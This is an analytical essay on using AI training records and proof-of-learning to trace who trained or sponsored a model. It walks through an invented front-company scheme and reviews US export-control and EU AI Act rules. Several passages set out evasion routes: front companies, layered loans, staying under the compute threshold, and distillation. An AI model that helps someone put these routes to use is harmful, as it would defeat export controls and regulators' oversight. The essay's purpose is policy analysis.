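The same openness makes a training record weaker proof of identity. Anyone can download Pythia's checkpoints, so having them doesn't show any connection to Pythia. The true developer has to rely on having published first or on a signing key, because it has no secret checkpoints to produce, unlike the developers in the ownership disputes that Jia and colleagues had in mind.

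Most commercial developers will not release their data and code, but they can prepare for a dispute by publishing only hashes. Solar Open's weights take about 205 gigabytes in 16-bit form, and a computer can hash a file of that size in minutes. The developer still has to keep the checkpoints, because nobody can check a hash against a deleted file.

### Questions to ask about a training log

A judge or journalist who receives a training log can learn a lot by asking ordinary questions, though they need a technical expert to answer some of them.

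1. Does the log lead to the published model? Compare the hash of its last checkpoint with the hash of the released file. If the developer trained the model further before release, ask for those logs as well.
2. What left the developer's control before the dispute? Published hashes are best. Records on a logging company's servers, bills for computing time and dated emails to outsiders also help.
3. How did the run begin? The first loss should be near the logarithm of the vocabulary size, and should not fall implausibly fast. If the run started from an earlier model, that model needs a record of its own.
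4. Who chose the parts that you saw? Have the developer hand over or hash the complete record, then pick a few stretches at random and ask an expert from neither side to repeat them.
5. Could the named chips have done this work in the time stated? The operator of the data centre may be able to confirm that they were busy.
6. If the accusation rests on similar weights, how similar are two models that have nothing to do with each other? Ask for the same measurement on several such pairs, and on a known copy.
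7. What is missing? Three months of training on hundreds of chips normally includes crashes and restarts, so a log without any is suspicious. Ask also about borrowed components and about text written by other models.
8. Whose name is on the computing account, the invoices and the signing key? The log can be genuine in every detail and still belong to a contractor.

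## From the record to the party behind the run

Upstage had entered the contest under its own name, so the only doubt was whether it had done the training. A company that trains a model for another party can produce an equally sound log, but the log will not identify that party.

The companies in this example are invented. Corvane, a large company in a country to which the United States restricts chip exports, wants a language model with 70 billion weights but doesn't want to be connected with its training. It lends $10 million to Pell, a start-up with six employees in another country. In a private contract, Pell agrees to train the model to Corvane's plan and hand over the weights. Pell rents 2,000 H100 chips for 60 days from a reseller, Tarn, which buys computing time in bulk from the cloud provider Ostrel. At $2.50 per chip-hour, the rent comes to $7.2 million. Pell then releases the model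 as its own work and gives its regulator a full training record. Pell is the operator and Corvane is the sponsor.

### Six links from the weights to the sponsor

An investigator starting from the released file has to establish six links to reach Corvane. The tenant in the table is the customer who had use of the chips.

| Link | Who signs what | What would confirm it | How it breaks |
|---|---|---|---|
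| Weights to transcript | Pell signs the hash of the released file and the commitment to the transcript | Repeating random segments; converting the last checkpoint into the released file | A forged record; further training after the last logged step |
| Transcript to chips | Each chip signs a hash of its share of the weights, or an attestation of the training program | Finding the same share in a re-run of that part of the transcript | Stolen chip keys; chips without snapshot firmware, which so far means all of them |
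| Chips to chip holder | The chipmaker signs each chip's certificate, and Ostrel signs for the delivery | Serial numbers on the machines; purchase records | Smuggling; unrecorded resale |
| Chip holder to tenant | Ostrel signs its usage log for Tarn's account, and Tarn signs its contract with Pell | Comparing the hours in the log with both sets of invoices | Ostrel knows only Tarn, and Tarn may lie or may never have checked Pell |
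| Tenant to operator | Pell's engineers submit the jobs with their personal keys | Payroll, login addresses, interviews | Corvane's engineers work through Pell's accounts |
| Operator to sponsor | Nobody, unless a law requires a declaration | Bank records, the private contract, witnesses | Payment through other firms; spoken instructions |

Suppose the investigator is 95% sure of each of the five links from the weights to the operator. If errors in the links are independent, the probability that all five hold is 0.95⁵, or about 77%. Pell can raise that figure by keeping better records, but this won't help the investigator connect the run to Corvane.

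Delivering the model also leaves little trace. Shavit points out that once a model exists, people can copy its weights without being detected. At 16 bits each, 70 billion weights take up 140 gigabytes, which fits on a memory card.

### Why a sound record cannot reveal the sponsor

Evidence helps an investigator choose between two explanations only if it is more likely under one than under the other. The likelihood ratio measures this. It is the probability of seeing the evidence if one explanation is true, divided by its probability if the other is true. The investigator multiplies the odds by this ratio:

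odds after = odds before × P(evidence | Pell worked for Corvane) / P(evidence | Pell worked for itself)

Suppose the investigator starts with a 20% suspicion that Pell worked for Corvane, which is odds of 1 to 4. A verifier then repeats 59 random segments of Pell's run, and all of them match the log. If Pell did the training, this happens about 99% of the time, whoever paid for it. The likelihood ratio is therefore 0.99/0.99 = 1, and the suspicion stays at 20%, as it would even if the verifier repeated every step of the run.

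This conclusion comes from reasoning rather than experiment, but the design of proof-of-learning supports it. Jia and colleagues built the protocol for two situations. In one, a company claims a model as its own, and the company is the prover. In the other, a model's owner sends parts of the training to outside workers and checks that they computed correctly, so the worker is the prover and the owner is the verifier. Both provers log the same things, and neither has to log who ordered the work.

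In practice the ratio may differ slightly from 1, because an experienced sponsor might insist on better record-keeping than a start-up would manage alone. If Pell's record would be sound 98% of the time with Corvane's help and 90% of the time without it, the ratio is 1.09, and the suspicion rises from 20% to 21%.

A record is much better evidence of which cluster did the work. Suppose Ostrel has a northern and a southern data centre, and the investigator thinks there is a 20% chance that the run was in the north. A northern chip has signed a weight snapshot that fits Pell's transcript. If the run was in the north, the chance of finding such a snapshot is perhaps 95%. If it was in the south, producing one would take a stolen chip key, and the chance is, say, 0.1%. The likelihood ratio is 950, which raises the probability that the run was in the north from 20% to 99.6%. If stolen keys were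 so common that false snapshots turned up 5% of the time, the ratio would fall to 19 and the probability to 83%.

The probabilities in the next table are guesses, meant only to show how much different kinds of evidence could change the investigator's beliefs about Corvane.

| Evidence | Chance if Pell worked for itself | Chance if Pell worked for Corvane | Ratio | A 20% suspicion becomes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
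| The repeated segments match the log | 99% | 99% | 1 | 20% |
| The usage logs show Pell's jobs on Ostrel's chips | 95% | 95% | 1 | 20% |
| Pell refuses to show its record | 20% | 60% | 3 | 43% |
| The money for the rent came from Corvane | 2% | 50% | 25 | 86% |
| The training data include Corvane's private files | 0.5% | 30% | 60 | 94% |
| The training data include none of those files | 99.5% | 70% | 0.7 | 15% |

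Investigators can't simply multiply these ratios, because two clues may have the same innocent explanation. If Corvane is an ordinary investor in Pell and also licensed some data to it, investigators will find both the money and the files even if Pell's own staff made every decision. Multiplying 25 by 60 would then greatly overstate the evidence that Corvane sponsored the run. To show sponsorship, investigators need evidence of who could change the training plan and who was entitled to the weights.

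### What the contents of a transcript can reveal

Re-execution can't show whether Corvane trained the model, but the files in the transcript might. The data might include documents that only Corvane had. The training code might call Corvane's internal software or contain folder names with its employees' user names. The job log records which accounts restarted the run after a crash, and when. If restarts were spread evenly around the clock, about 17 of 50 manual restarts would fall within the eight hours that are office time for Corvane and night for Pell. If 40 did, that would be some evidence that Corvane's staff, not Pell's, restarted the run.

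Commitments strengthen this evidence. If Pell has to commit to its data and code before training, it must remove every trace of Corvane before it knows whether anyone will become suspicious. Otherwise, it can assemble the record afterwards and take its time cleaning the files.

Such traces can also be false. The malware that disrupted the opening of the 2018 Winter Olympics contained code that pointed to North Korean hackers, but the US Justice Department later charged Russian military intelligence officers with the attack. Someone who wanted to implicate Corvane could add a few of its leaked files to the data. Staff accounts are harder to fake, because an outsider would need working logins for weeks.

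Methods for checking a run without seeing its secrets, such as a zero-knowledge proof or a neutral cluster that reports only pass or fail, remove most of this evidence because they hide the data, code and accounts that could point to a sponsor. An investigator who already has some of Corvane's files could recover some of the evidence by hashing them and asking whether any of the hashes appear in the committed dataset, but this finds only exact copies. A neutral cluster could also search for near-copies and report only how many it finds.

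The model itself may contain evidence that the transcript lacks. Jia and colleagues describe dataset inference, a test companies can use to check whether a suspect model is a stolen copy of one trained on their own data. An investigator with Corvane's files could try this test on Pell's release. A positive result would link the model to the files, but not to whoever supplied them.

### Clearing a suspect

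Training records can be more useful for ruling a company out. Suppose a newspaper claims that Pell only lent its name and that Brask, a rival with 5,000 H100s of its own, did the training. Pell's run took 120,000 chip-days over 60 days. Brask's chips could provide 300,000 in that time, and verified records show that 290,000 of those went to other work. That leaves 10,000, a twelfth of what the run needed, so Brask can't have done it on those chips.

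This defence requires Brask to account for nearly all of its chips. Shavit's weight snapshots could make that account credible. Until they exist, Brask would depend on its own logs and the data centre's power and network records. Brask could also have rented chips elsewhere or bought some that no register lists.

The defence works only against the charge of running the training job. Corvane could account for every hour on every chip it owns and still be the sponsor, because the training took place on Ostrel's machines. To clear itself, Corvane would also have to open its books to the investigator and explain the $10 million loan.

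### When a record is false or missing

Shavit compares a company's refusal of verification to refusing a financial audit, and treats it as a sign of guilt. This inference is fair only if the company had a duty to cooperate. Without one, an honest start-up might refuse because the transcript is its most valuable secret, so refusal has a ratio of only 3 in the table.

If the law requires Pell to declare in writing who funded the run, the regulator can punish a false declaration without first showing that the training itself was illegal. Shavit assumes a "covert adversary", a party that breaks the rules only if it can still appear to comply. Penalties for false records should work well against such a party, since each lie adds a way to get caught.

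The penalty also has to fall on someone it would deter. A fine on Pell would achieve little, because Pell has six employees and few assets, and Corvane could let it go bankrupt and set up another company. Personal liability for the director who signs, or penalties for Tarn if it never asked who its customer was, would be harder to ignore.

### Matching the released model to the log

The link from weights to transcript is harder to establish than it looks, because a hash matches only if every bit of the file is the same. Developers commonly train with 32-bit weights and release them in a smaller format. In the toy run, the final weight of 0.72 becomes 0.71875 in bfloat16 and about 0.7202 in float16. The three files contain nearly the same number, but their hashes are unrelated.

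A verifier who has the 32-bit checkpoint can round it to bfloat16 and compare the result with the release. But each bfloat16 value stands for about 65,000 different 32-bit values, so nobody can work out the logged hash from the release alone.

A chip's hash also depends on how the training software divided the model among the chips. If a small matrix has the rows (1, 2) and (3, 4), a chip that holds the top row hashes 1 and 2, while a chip that holds the left column hashes 1 and 3. If Pell released the exact weights from the chips and only the division were unknown, an investigator could try the likely divisions. Hashing a 140-gigabyte model under 1,000 divisions at one gigabyte per second takes about 39 hours.

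Even then, a snapshot will match the released file only if the chip took it after the last training step. At Shavit's example rate of 0.1 snapshots per chip per day, Pell's 2,000 chips would take 200 a day. If the final weights stayed in memory for ten minutes before the job ended, the expected number of matching snapshots would be 1.4, and the chance of at least one would be 75%. If they stayed for one minute, the chance would be 13%. All other snapshots show earlier states of the model, and only the transcript can connect them to the release.

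Pell could avoid most of these difficulties by publishing the conversion program and the hashes of the last checkpoint and each released file. A verifier with access to the checkpoint could then repeat the conversion in minutes. If Pell changes the weights after the last logged step, the verifier has to compare the weights instead, as in the Solar Open dispute.

### Models with several authors

More than one party may have trained a model. Suppose Corvane does the final training itself. Pell's record would then be sound but would end before the stage that gave the model its final behaviour. Pell's run used about 10²⁵ operations, if the chips ran at full speed, and fine-tuning with 1% of that takes about 1,160 chip-days, or 100 chips for 12 days. A verifier therefore needs a record for each stage, each with its own signer. Jia and colleagues require a similar chain of proofs for starting weights.

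In its July 2025 guidelines on the AI Act, the European Commission suggested that a company that modifies a general-purpose model becomes the provider of the modified version if the modification takes more than a third of the computation used in the original training. Corvane's 1% is far below that.

Distillation is even harder to trace. A developer trains a new, usually smaller model, the student, to imitate the outputs of an existing one, the teacher. Corvane could collect Pell's model, distil it on its own chips and release only the student, with an accurate record of a small run from random weights. Jia and colleagues list distillation among the ways to spoof a proof, since a thief could use it to obtain a valid proof for a model that performs like the stolen one. But Corvane would not need to forge anything, because it did train the student, and the training log would lead only to Corvane's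 chips. If Pell had watermarked the teacher's output, the watermark might still reveal the link to Pell's model.

### What would have to be added

A trainer can tie a run to its public key K by adding K to the first commitment. Anyone can generate a key, though, so K has to be shown to belong to a known company. A certificate authority, such as a regulator or an approved private firm, would check Pell's registration documents and the identity of its directors, then sign a certificate that links K to Pell. The certificate could include the 20-character legal entity identifier that companies trading in financial markets already have.

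Pell would also sign a declaration D before the run. It would name whoever pays for more than a certain share of the run, whoever can change the training plan, and whoever will receive the weights. The commitment then becomes

h = H(H(specification) ∘ R(data) ∘ R(W₀) ∘ K ∘ H(D))

where R stands for a Merkle root. This fixes the declaration before Pell knows whether the model will attract attention. Suppose that the threat of prosecution deters half of all fronts from signing a false declaration, while 99% of independent companies sign a true one. A signed "no outside sponsor" then has a ratio of about 0.5, and the 20% suspicion falls to 11%. The declaration shows little by itself, but if bank records later contradict it, the regulator has a dated lie with a name on it.

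Payment records are the most promising addition, because $7.2 million is difficult to move without a bank. Tarn would have to record the account that paid each invoice. A bank can identify the owner of that account and the source of the deposits. But if Corvane lends to one company, which lends to another, which lends to Pell, the investigator needs a bank's cooperation at every stage, possibly in several countries. Prepaid computing credits and cryptocurrency would make the trail longer.

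None of this stops a company from lending its identity. Storing the key in a device that never reveals it prevents copying, but Pell can still carry the device to Corvane's office or sign whatever Corvane sends. Pell can also sell the transcript, and a buyer who also needs the key could acquire Pell itself, with its certificate, clean history and signing device. Certificates should lapse when a company is acquired, and the new owner should have to reapply. A rule based only on shareholdings would not cover a lender like Corvane, because a lender is not an owner.

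### What the law requires at the end of 2026

Until recently, Corvane would hardly have needed a front company to get around US export controls. In *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026), the law firm Wiley Rein recounts that the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the Commerce Department agency that runs export controls, decided in 2009 that the controls did not cover providing computing power through the cloud, and confirmed this in 2014. A company that couldn't legally buy the chips could therefore rent them abroad.

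The Commerce Department tried another approach in January 2024. Its proposed rule, described in Baker Botts' *U.S. Government Proposes New Requirements for U.S. IaaS Providers*, would have made American cloud providers and their foreign resellers verify the identity of foreign customers and keep records. They would also have had to tell the government when foreigners used their services to train large AI models that could assist cyberattacks. The rule would have covered Tarn as well as Ostrel, if Ostrel were American. *AI Cloud KYC Proposed Rule (Department of Commerce)*, an entry in the AGORA database of AI law, lists the proposal as not enacted, based on a copy from March 2025.

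Export controls have since moved in the same direction. In January 2026, BIS's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) changed the conditions for selling certain chips to China, which now require recipients to screen remote users with know-your-customer procedures. In May, BIS's *Guidance Regarding Enforcement of License Requirements for Advanced Computing Items* (2026) confirmed that sellers need a licence whenever the buyer's ultimate parent company is headquartered in Macau or a country under a US arms embargo, such as China, even if the buyer is elsewhere. Crowell & Moring's *BIS Confirms Advanced Chip License Requirements Extend to D:5 and Macau-Headquartered Entities* (2026) advises exporters to check who ultimately owns their customers.

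The largest change took effect on 19 November 2026. BIS's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) requires a seller to have a licence to supply advanced chips if it knows that a data centre will use them to provide significant computing power, directly or indirectly, "to or for" a company from those places. Data centres, foreign chip factories and chip exporters must investigate their customers, including indirect ownership and control. A data centre that later starts to serve such a company also needs a licence. Data centres that were serving such companies before the rule came out have 90 days, until mid-February 2027, to obtain one. BIS (2026) said in its announcement that the rule is meant to prevent circumvention of the existing restrictions through data centres in third countries.

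Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access and Advanced IC Design* (2026) puts the threshold for "significant" at 12 million units of total processing performance, at one data centre or several linked ones. Total processing performance is roughly a chip's speed in trillions of operations per second multiplied by the number of bits in each value. An H100 has about 16,000 units, so the threshold is about 750 H100s.

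Pell's 2,000 chips are well above this threshold, but the threshold limits how much computing power a company uses at once, not in total. With 700 chips, Pell could do the same 120,000 chip-days of work in 171 days and stay below it, as long as the data centre served no other customers whose use counts towards the threshold.

The words "to or for" cover Corvane even though it owns no part of Pell, but in practice much depends on the word "knowledge". In US export law, knowledge includes awareness of a high probability, and a company can't escape it by deliberately avoiding the facts. If Ostrel asks about ownership, it will learn only that Pell's founder holds all the shares, which is true. To learn more, it would have to ask about loans and contracts, and Pell could lie.

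Two other measures have similar limits. A rule that BIS issued in September 2025 extends its restrictions on listed companies to firms in which those companies hold at least half the shares. The rule would not cover a lender, and BIS's *Extension of the Suspension of Expansion of End-User Controls for Affiliates* (2026) suspends it until 10 January 2027. The Cloud Security Act, a bill that two members of the House of Representatives introduced in June 2026, would let cloud providers voluntarily report suspected misuse to the Commerce Department, according to IANS's *US Lawmakers Target China AI Loophole with Cloud Security Act* (2026), but Ostrel would first have to suspect misuse.

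These American measures mostly concern customers and chips, not what a customer trained. The European Union's AI Act comes closer to requiring a training record, because the provider of a general-purpose model has to keep technical documentation of the training process, data and computation. The Act defines the provider as whoever develops a model, or has one developed, and puts it on the market under its own name. A sponsor that sells the model under its own brand therefore can't pass the duty to its contractor. Corvane avoids the duty because the model carries Pell's name. The documentation is also the provider's own description of the training, not a transcript that someone else can re-run.

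### The case for and against such duties

The best argument for customer checks is that providers currently benefit from knowing little about their customers. A reseller that asks few questions attracts customers who don't want to answer them, and it also faces less liability under a "knowledge" test. A clear list of questions that every provider must ask would reduce that advantage. Shavit notes that governments already make companies keep records to prove that they follow the rules, with financial transactions as the standard example.

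A duty to publish hashes and keep the files would cost little. If Pell saved one full checkpoint a day, at ten bytes per weight, it would have 42 terabytes after 60 days. At $20 per terabyte per month, storing them for five years would cost about $50,000, or 0.7% of the rent. Frequent checkpoints and regular re-execution would cost far more. Shavit expects developers to accept a 1% overhead much more readily than a 20% one. He adds that the strictest verification measures in the history of arms control may have reduced compliance.

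Customer checks also fall mainly on customers with nothing to hide, while a determined sponsor can find a director with a real passport. The checks would still have some value, since every person who joins a scheme like Corvane's is a potential witness. *Comment on Advanced Computing Chips Rule*, from the Georgetown research centre CSET, recommended against restricting Chinese companies' access to American cloud services. One reason was that export controls based on a company's headquarters, introduced in October 2023, had already dealt with the route that worried CSET most, Chinese cloud companies with data centres outside China. This argument doesn't cover a Chinese customer who rents from a cloud company in a third country, a case the November 2026 rule addresses.

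Privacy is a more serious objection to training records than to customer checks. A cloud provider usually knows whom it bills, and banks manage to follow similar rules. A training transcript may contain personal data from millions of people, along with the developer's most valuable methods, and a government archive of transcripts would be a target for thieves. If developers kept the files and published only their hashes, the government wouldn't need an archive, but an investigator would need legal power to demand the files. Declarations of sponsors would also reveal which companies are investing in which models, so a regulator should probably keep each one sealed until it has a reason to open it.

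Requiring identity-bound keys from everyone could harm open development. Volunteer groups often have no legal form, and some contributors use pseudonyms, so no certificate authority could issue them a company key. The AI Act exempts openly released models from its technical documentation requirements unless they fall into the systemic-risk class. A compute threshold would similarly spare small projects. Training with 10²⁵ operations would cost at least $7 million at Pell's rental price, which few volunteer groups can afford. But the threshold would also spare a sponsor who starts from somebody else's open model. Corvane could do its 1,160 chip-days of fine-tuning for about $70,000, without a loan to Pell, a certificate or a declaration.
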